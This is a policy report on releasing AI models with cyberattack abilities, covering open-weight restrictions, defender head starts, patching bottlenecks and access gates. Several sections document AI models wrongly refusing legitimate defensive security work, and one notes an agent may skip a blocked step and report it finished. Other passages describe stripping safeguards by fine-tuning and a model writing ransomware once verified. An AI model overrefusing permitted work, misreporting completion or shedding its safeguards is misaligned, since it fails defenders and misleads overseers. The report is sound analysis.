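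On a scale based on public tools, scores fall as open-weight models improve. A jailbreak that let Fable 5 build a complete browser exploit might have scored highly in July, when Kimi K3 couldn't build one, but the same jailbreak might have scored much lower after GLM-5.3 came out. The lower score makes sense for an official deciding whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawing it would no longer keep the ability from attackers. But it is a poor guide to how good a company's safeguards are, because every developer could excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to another developer's.

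Anthropic would also benefit from a lenient scale, and it is still unclear who would control the final version. An outside body could reduce both problems by choosing which public tools to use for comparison and updating the list on a fixed schedule.

### Should open weights be restricted too?

If it makes sense to restrict access to Claude and GPT, it seems odd to let anyone download a model with similar abilities. Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 renewed the dispute over open-weight models in the autumn. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open-weight releases, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to produce more of them. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run their own.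 Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned about open-weight models with leading security skills, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported.

The main argument for restriction is that nobody can undo an open-weight release. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous jailbreak, it can repair its filters the same week, but Z.ai can't fix the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers. Anyone who has a copy can also remove the trained refusals in minutes by fine-tuning the model on a few dozen examples.

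Supporters of open weights worry more about who controls the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open weights. Open weights also have practical benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no provider or government can cut off its access overnight, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June.

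*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with graphics processors, and most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes expects users in these countries to turn to unofficial channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules if they lose open-weight models, and monitoring is weaker there. The evidence is indirect. It includes a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that some people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion does more harm than the restrictions prevent.

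Gomes also points out that people can strip the safeguards from closed models. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a weakness, but OpenAI can screen or close such a service, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

The strongest practical objection to a ban on publishing weights is that an American law wouldn't bind the companies whose open-weight models had the best security results in these tests. Those companies, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are all Chinese. The law would stop American companies from offering an alternative, and American users who wanted an open-weight model would probably choose a Chinese one. A ban could work only if China joined it, and even then the existing copies would remain in circulation.

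Gomes would rather control the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This might eventually help with very large models, but it would take years, and the chips already in data centres lack the necessary features. Chips that report on their users' work would also raise serious privacy concerns, as Gomes acknowledges.

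Developers can act sooner by testing a model before they publish it. A company can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, whereas users lose only a few weeks if a harmless one is delayed. Z.ai's two-week delay was therefore sensible, though it gave software makers very little time to fix the flaws the model can find. AISI doesn't expect any single measure to guarantee safety, but thinks a combination of changes to training, safeguards, audits and access could reduce the risk.

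## Does giving vetted defenders a head start pay off?

A head start works if defenders fix their software and users install the fixes before attackers get a comparable model. Large companies in Project Glasswing fixed hundreds of flaws in their own products within weeks. Open-source maintainers have been much slower. By the time an open-weight model nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, they had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

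### The case for differential access

Differential access means giving out an AI model's security abilities in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. Its supporters think developers focus too much on the harm an ability could do and too little on the defenders who could use it. If a developer withholds a flaw-finding model from everybody, the flaws stay in the software. A foreign intelligence service may still steal the model or build its own, and defenders then face its attacks with older tools.

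How much a developer should restrict access depends on the risk. If an ability is already common, the developer can promote access by publishing the model, subsidising its use or helping hospitals install it. At medium risk, it can manage access through vetting and tiers, as Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program do. For abilities that could give a small criminal gang the skills of a state, it can deny access by default and admit only a handful of defenders, which is close to how Glasswing began. Even then, the developer or a government can use the model to test the systems of organisations without access and give them the results.

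Which defenders get early access depends on how much others rely on them and how safely they can use the model. The maker of a phone operating system meets both criteria, because it has a large security team and one of its repairs can protect a billion phones. A small water company matters a great deal to its town, but it may have only one computer technician, who can't act on a list of 300 flaws and whose laptop would give attackers an easy route to the model. The water company would probably gain more if its software suppliers had access.

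### The head start as a race

The argument for a head start assumes that the selected defenders act before attackers catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this as a simple mathematical model. Selected defenders get the AI model today and need time to put protection in place. Meanwhile, adversaries look for a substitute, which they might steal, buy from a reseller or download. The head start works if the protection is ready before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release date set by the developer.

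Nobody knows how long either side will take, so Commey gives each an average speed. Defenders deploy protection at a rate μ (mu) per year. If μ is 2.5, they need 1/2.5 of a year on average, or about five months. Adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ (lambda). If λ is 0.95, they need a little over a year on average. The defender-first window lasts τ (tau) years. The chance that protection comes first is then

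μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction at the start is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. At these rates, it is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes, which is 0.87 for a seven-month window. Multiplying the two gives 0.63.

The table shows how the result changes with each side's speed. The top and bottom rows use Commey's rates, and the two middle rows change only the defenders' speed.

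| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to find a substitute | 4-month window | 7-month window | 12-month window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2.4 months (μ = 5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
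| 24 months (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If defenders deploy twice as fast, the chance that a seven-month head start works rises from 0.63 to 0.81. Extending the head start indefinitely, without faster deployment, would raise it only to 0.72. If defenders need two years and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start works about one time in nine, and a longer one hardly helps.

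Commey assumed these rates for illustration. The four-to-seven-month lag that the AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models doesn't provide them, because it doesn't measure the delay a particular attacker faces or how fast defenders work.

The formula simplifies the race by assuming that an adversary who has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next week than one who began yesterday. That may be true of theft, but open-weight releases tend to follow the best closed models after some months and reach every adversary on the same day. The formula covers only one deployment, so it doesn't account for a company with forty weak points that is still unsafe after repairing thirty-nine. Commey also leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the selected defenders, although outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

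### When withholding a model delays defenders more

Most defenders are not selected for access and, like adversaries, have to find substitutes. In Commey's model, restricting access gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over these defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster.

The baseline assumes that adversaries get substitutes faster than outside defenders do, at a rate of 0.95 a year against 0.70. After a year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and an outside defender has a 50% chance. A public release would therefore add less to what adversaries can do than to what outside defenders can do, since a larger share of adversaries would already have a substitute.

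Under other assumptions, adversaries gain more from a release than defenders do. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, a release adds 3.7 times as much ability to adversaries as to defenders after a year. Adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders can also gain more, if the model is several times as useful for attack as for defence.

It is unclear which case is closer to reality. An intelligence service can steal a model or run a very large one on its own computers, which a volunteer who maintains an image library can't do. But the volunteer can legally use any open-weight model through a hosting company as soon as it comes out, so the two may get some substitutes at about the same time. Any advantage then depends on who starts using the model sooner.

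Opportunistic criminals complicate the case for release. Commey assumes that they rarely look for substitutes, so a public release would give them almost the full benefit of the model. Customer checks are also best at stopping these criminals. Even if a state already has an equivalent model, restriction may still keep the ability from thousands of petty extortionists. That argument gets weaker as open-weight models become easier to use.

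### Which release policy comes out best

Commey also compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. He scores each policy by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for releasing weights that nobody can recall.

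With the baseline numbers, the defender-first window scores −1.07, narrowly better than safeguarded open weights at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and unsafeguarded weights −1.96. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

Commey then varied thirteen of the assumptions at once, in 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights won in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and unsafeguarded weights in 6.8%. These percentages show how much of the range Commey chose to examine favours each policy, not how likely each policy is to be right. Controlled access's share falls to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rises to 32.3% with wider ones, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights.

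Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% when many independent defenders each added protection that a few selected ones could not. The assumed benefits of wide access, such as privacy and competition, mattered at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes. The window came out best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of those its lead was less than 0.01.

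These results aren't enough to decide what Anthropic should do with Mythos. In Commey's model, the defender-first window ends when anyone can download the weights. Anthropic kept its weights private and released Fable 5 as a hosted service with strong safeguards, a policy somewhere between the window and controlled access. The scores also measure outcomes for society as a whole. A company earns money from exclusive access whether or not the access makes anyone safer, so it may want to keep a window open longer than is best for society.

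### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic announced in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, about six weeks after the project's launch. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software, and several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

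The head start seems to have worked for Firefox, which provides the best evidence of repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high-severity and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Browsers usually update themselves, so these repairs probably reached most users quickly.

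Outsiders can't say the same of most partners. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, no public count includes the repair. There is some indirect evidence, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. By convention, finders wait up to 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. But this reason gets weaker every month, and it never prevented partners from publishing how many flaws they had repaired.

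### Counting the open-source repairs

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to check. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and maintainers had patched 629, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%.

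The independent count is much lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, an increase of only 15 fixes since early September.

Both numbers come from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted the individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen concludes that VulnCheck's choice makes the results look worse than they are, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The dashboard figure is probably closer to the truth. An earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives it as 421 in early September, so it rose by 208, not 15, in about two months. Anthropic should still explain why its two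 records differ by a factor of three.

Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair, since these are candidates that Claude produced before anyone checked them. Security firms had reviewed only a sixth of them (6,376) and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, a rate that counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

VulnCheck was also alarmed that the number of duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670, which it took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't support this, because it defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's worry is still reasonable, because Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them.

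#### How serious were the flaws?

Claude's severity ratings seem too high. Garrity found that among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, had an even worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 of the 34 published ones and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to VulnCheck and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Curl is one of the most carefully checked open-source projects, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most. But its experience is still a reason not to treat unreviewed reports as confirmed vulnerabilities.

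VulnCheck found 442 entries in the CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence against the danger. It could equally mean that the fixes came in time, which is the purpose of a head start. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody reported early.

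Some of this work didn't need a head start. Anthropic's totals include flaws found by its other Claude models, and the dashboard covers discoveries since November 2025, five months before Glasswing. Anthropic doesn't break down the repairs by model, so nobody outside the company can tell how many depended on restricted access to Mythos.

### Why repair is the bottleneck

Checking and repairing flaws now takes far longer than finding them. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can disclose bugs, and acknowledges that it has yet to report many of those it has confirmed. In May, several maintainers told the company they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down.

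Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of each accepted repair by dividing the total cost by the number of real flaws. The total includes generating candidates, checking them, preparing evidence and a patch, and having the maintainer review and release it.

Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $20 each, and half are real. Checking each candidate takes two hours at $100 an hour, or $200,000 in total. Preparing and reviewing a repair for each of the 500 real flaws takes eight hours at the same rate, or $400,000 in total. With the $20,000 for the model, each repair costs $1,240. If the model were free, each repair would still cost $1,200. If it produced ten times as many candidates, defenders would need 60,000 hours of skilled work instead of 6,000.

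In open source, much of that work falls on volunteers. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes it from the viewpoint of a packager for Gentoo, a version of Linux. Even after discarding the junk reports, a maintainer must judge how serious each remaining report is and whether a proposed fix breaks something else. If a doubtful flaw already has a CVE entry, security scanners keep flagging it and users ask why nobody has fixed it.

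Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they own, because they don't have to report them to strangers or wait for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That model was generally available, so a well-staffed company may fix more flaws without exclusive access to a model than an overworked volunteer would with it.

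AI models can both find flaws and write patches, so repair should take less work too. But the maintainer still has to judge whether each patch is safe to ship, and reading 50 AI-written patches from strangers takes time even if all of them are good. The agent will probably help more if it also runs the project's tests and shows that the flaw is gone.

Anthropic has changed its approach in response. In June it announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In August it launched a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Credits can pay for patches and tests, but maintainers may have more use for money to pay for their time. In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that maintainers can run on request. By then, Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to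 projects that wanted everything at once. Sending unchecked reports gets information out faster, but maintainers have to do the checking instead of Anthropic's contractors.

### From a patch to protection

A released patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers who patched a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. That average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them.

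Projects sometimes fix a flaw in their newest code but never fix it in an older release that they still support and people still use. The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls this a "backport gap". Bressers (2026) explains in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

Users then take weeks or months to install released patches. In 2025, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes, so AI didn't cause the decline, but it will add to the workload of organisations that were already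 falling behind.

Other measurements also show slow patching. The rating company Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The security company Detectify examined 1,293 firms and found that 86% to 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old, according to *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026). The Detectify figure exaggerates the typical delay because a count of open flaws misses most of those that firms repair within a week.

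If repair times follow the pattern in Commey's model, a median of 87 days corresponds to a rate of about 2.9 a year, close to the assumed 2.5. This is mostly a coincidence. Commey counts repair time from when defenders get the AI model, so it also includes finding the flaw, checking it, reporting it and writing the patch. The true rate for open-source software is therefore probably well below 2.5.

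Publishing a patch also starts another race, between attackers and the organisations that have yet to install it. If the maintainers of the ticket seller's image library release a version that repairs a flaw, an attacker's agent can compare it with the old version, see which check they added and build an image that exploits the flaw. If the ticket seller takes the median 43 days to update, the attacker has about six weeks to build and use that image. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can now build exploits from such public clues, so keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready protects users less than it used to. On this view, a head start in finding flaws could even harm organisations that are slow to update, by producing more patches for attackers to study.

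Some projects are no longer keeping less serious flaws secret. Cornelißen writes that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it gets so many reports.

### What had been repaired when a substitute arrived

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in late August is a rough test of the head start. Anyone can download the model, and it builds exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners had been using for less than five months. Around the time of the release, Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software and 421 patches.

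This comparison makes the situation look worse than it is. Many of the candidates were false, minor or duplicates, and Anthropic sent the most serious ones for review first. GLM-5.3 also may not be able to find the same flaws, since ExploitBench tests only how well a model exploits known ones. And the dashboard leaves out the partners' own products, where most of the quick fixes probably happened.

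Even so, a five-month head start was too short to fix most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had found. Many maintainers hadn't yet received the reports.

### What would have to be measured

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Three are how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute, how long ordinary defenders take to get one, and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. The other three are how much harm comes from attackers who could act only after a public release, how much extra protection a wider group of defenders would produce, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

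Anthropic could supply some of this from its own records by publishing when Claude found each flaw, when the maintainer got the report, and when the patch came out. The ledger already stores a digital fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can later check that Anthropic didn't change the details. Software makers could add how many users had installed the patch after 30 and 90 days. Glasswing's partners could release totals for their own products without describing individual flaws.

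Measuring how quickly attackers catch up is harder, because they don't report their progress. But researchers could give each new open-weight model old versions of the affected programs and ask it to find the flaws without seeing the patches. If GLM-5.3 found 30% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and half of those had no patch when its weights came out, the head start would have failed for about 15% of the flaws. The researchers would have to make sure the model hadn't learned about the flaws from public reports.

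It would also help to compare projects that got early access with similar ones that didn't. Anthropic chose its partners because they were important and capable, so they would probably have repaired their software faster anyway. When a company can't admit every suitable applicant at once, it could admit some at random a few months earlier and compare how many serious flaws each group still had at the end of that period.

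Commey suggests that developers tie the length of a window to progress instead of the calendar, measured for example by tested patches, the share of important open-source projects covered, and help for organisations that couldn't install repairs alone. The White House's Gold Eagle initiative, which has sorted AI-assisted reports of flaws and passed them to defenders since July, could collect such figures, though its announcement gave none on repairs. Slow defenders, or a company that profits from exclusive access, could keep the window open indefinitely. Setting a fixed latest date would prevent that, as would ending the window early once an open-weight model can find most of the same flaws.

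## Whom do the gates wrongly shut out, and at what cost?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events and help work out what the agents had done. They first tried leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

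These refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, since it lists log analysis, incident response and taking apart malicious software among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers shouldn't block. It also says that the classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that this "safety margin" is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Hugging Face is the kind of organisation that trusted-access programmes are meant for, but applying takes time. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Even at Anthropic's current two-day target for Defense Access, a company that applied on the first day would have waited through half the attack.

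Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. Running the model there also keeps stolen passwords and the attacker's data in-house. Hugging Face adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A small town's council would find the advice to self-host harder to follow, because it probably has no server big enough for GLM-5.2 and nobody who knows how to run it.

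### How often models refuse honest work

The most detailed measurements come from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that the students sent to AI models.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
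| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a claim to be authorised | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |

Students who explained that they were defenders got more refusals than those who didn't. Removing the explanation from the same requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so the models may have learned to refuse more often when someone claims to be. This supports trusted access, because a company that has checked a customer's status can loosen the safeguards without relying on what the customer types.

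The study is a poor guide to today's refusal rates because the researchers tested models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) and counted vague answers as refusals. They found no refusals for log analysis, the task that Hugging Face couldn't get done in 2026.

Campbell and colleagues warn that refusals may do more harm when an agent works alone. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent cleaning up after a break-in may skip the blocked step and report that it has finished.

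More recent figures are less specific. In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That average could hide a much higher rate for defenders. If one session in fifty is security work, the safeguards could interrupt every security session while the overall rate stayed well under 5%.

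The safeguards can divert a larger share of difficult work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

Refusals also depend heavily on the company. *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models identical biology prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider was a good predictor of refusal, and Anthropic's API was especially likely to refuse. Rates for security work may be quite different, but a customer refused by one company may well get an answer from another.

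Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, points out that attackers can switch to a model that doesn't refuse, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, while most defenders can't. A defender's employer may have approved only one AI supplier, for instance, or forbidden Chinese models.

### Blocked developers and rejected applicants

Individual complaints show what goes wrong, but not how often. Users have complained on GitHub that Claude Code blocked them from hardening their own software, installing firmware on devices and running routine system audits. yurukusa (2026) collected several of these complaints in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* and found that one block could make the rest of a session unusable. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the security researcher Tim Becker had the same problem in April, when he couldn't resume several sessions. Becker was developing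 exploits, which Anthropic may have meant to block.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), another single account, reports that Claude Code refused to help Helton, a security worker, look for patterns in new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Helton got into Anthropic's verification programme a few days later. Claude Code then wrote ransomware when asked, although the approval email had ruled that out. If this account is right, the programme delayed harmless work and then failed to stop a much more harmful request.

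Some applicants pass the identity check and still don't get in. On OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that Persona had confirmed their identity but OpenAI's programme kept rejecting them (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals. Anthropic had accepted the researcher immediately, and a colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's programme after a few tries. The researcher suspected a software fault, caused by first applying as an organisation by mistake. This is one person's account, but the reply from support suggests that other applicants in the same position would also have had no way to change the decision.

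OpenAI has also at times blocked Codex accounts that it had wrongly flagged from completing verification, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a developer's blog post (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan recommends applying for Daybreak Blue before any emergency, because approval typically takes several business days.

Anthropic and OpenAI could show how common these problems are by publishing how many people apply, how many they reject and how many get in on a second attempt.

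### Skilled people without an organisation

Independent researchers can get only Defense Access from Anthropic and, with a few exceptions, only Blue from OpenAI. This excludes some very capable people. A bug bounty hunter who works alone often needs a working exploit to convince a company that a flaw is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations with Red Team Access.

Registering a company doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic asks small firms for two certified testers, so a one-person firm would need other proof, such as a CVE credit. Its owner would also have to attest to background checks, which makes little sense when the owner is the only person to check.

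Providers have reasons to treat organisations differently from individuals. Colleagues at a company may notice misuse, and the company has more to lose. But a criminal can register a business more easily than build up ten years of published research, so a rule that counts only the business will sometimes admit a criminal and refuse a genuine researcher.

### Photo IDs, face scans and stored prompts

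Since 8 July, Anthropic's privacy policy has covered ID scans, selfies and facial templates, which are measurements that software uses to recognise a face, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A leaked template is harder to remedy than a leaked password because people can't easily change their faces.

Anthropic replies that Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but don't copy or store the images. Persona may use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within limits Anthropic sets.

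The advantage of this arrangement is that a thief who broke into Anthropic wouldn't find customers' passport photos next to their prompts. But Persona also works for OpenAI and many other companies, so a break-in at Persona could affect all their customers. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page gave no specific retention period. It also cited a US government watchdog's concern that a few vendors hold so much identity data. Users objected too, and Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* pointed out that Persona had recently been in a controversy involving the chat service Discord.

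Customers in Anthropic's security programme usually have to give up zero data retention too, and when the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it kept data from all traffic to them for 30 days, according to Forrester. Retention is a particular problem in security work, because an incident log can contain live passwords and a scan can reveal unrepaired flaws. Anthropic exempts only internal work, so a consultancy that investigates breaches for hospitals doesn't qualify, even if its contracts forbid outside storage.

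A few people can't safely give their names. Suppose a researcher is studying spyware that her government uses against journalists. If she sends her passport to an American company, she creates a record that connects her to this work, and a thief or a court might obtain it. She may prefer to publish under a pseudonym, as many security researchers do, and use an open-weight model at home.

Other people lack an accepted form of ID. Anthropic rejects photocopies, student cards, mobile driving licences and temporary paper IDs. An American whose new licence is still in the post may have to wait a few weeks, while a refugee whose only document is a paper certificate may have to wait much longer.

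### When the gatekeeper is also a competitor

A start-up that builds a security product on Claude must tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which may compete with that product.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes two earlier disputes that show why start-ups worry, though neither involved a security check.

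In May 2025, newspapers reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding agent that relied heavily on Claude. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Frustrated users left for competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The sale to OpenAI never happened, and Windsurf later offered Claude again.

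In January 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by xAI, a rival AI developer whose staff were using it through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan consider the restriction an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. Anthropic's motive is easy to understand in both cases, since few companies want to help their main rivals. But Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf and Cursor, so it could gain customers by making those products worse.

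Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule, modelled on the rules that stop telephone and internet companies from favouring some customers. An AI company that sells access to its models would have to treat similar customers, including its own product teams, alike in access, speed, price and quality. It could still offer tiers at different prices and refuse service because of crime, security risks or links to hostile countries. Congress could pass such a rule, the Federal Trade Commission could try to write one, courts could impose neutrality in antitrust cases, or the companies could adopt it themselves.

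One objection is that competition already protects customers, who can move to another model. Ramzanali and Rajan's own figures partly support this. OpenAI had half the market for model access at the end of 2023, but only 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40%. They answer that even a short period of dominance can put a start-up out of business. This is plausible for a security product, whose maker may have no alternative if only one company's model can find a certain kind of flaw.

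The security exception is a bigger weakness for trusted access. Every rejection is formally a security decision, so an AI company could turn away a competitor and cite risk as the reason. This would be harder if the company had to apply the same written standards to its own products. For example, if Anthropic lets Claude Security use Mythos 5 under certain controls, it would have to offer the model on the same terms to any rival scanner with equivalent controls. The company should also keep its reviewers separate from its product teams, who could learn a great deal from competitors' applications.

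### Appeals and vouching

The least expensive remedy is an appeal to a person who can see the applicant's file and correct a mistake. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those with better evidence but not those who don't know why they were rejected. Anthropic can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

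A detailed explanation of a rejection would help attackers pass next time, but companies can tell an applicant that a photo was blurred, a name didn't match or a plan wasn't eligible without revealing how they detect criminals. Reviewing these cases by hand would also be manageable. In the earlier example of 20,000 applicants, the company wrongly flagged 199 honest ones, and one reviewer could spend an hour with each of them in about five weeks.

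Published criteria let people tell before applying whether they have a chance. Anthropic gives general reasons why it might reject an organisation, such as work outside defence or an identity it can't confirm. OpenAI could follow Anthropic's example and list the evidence it accepts.

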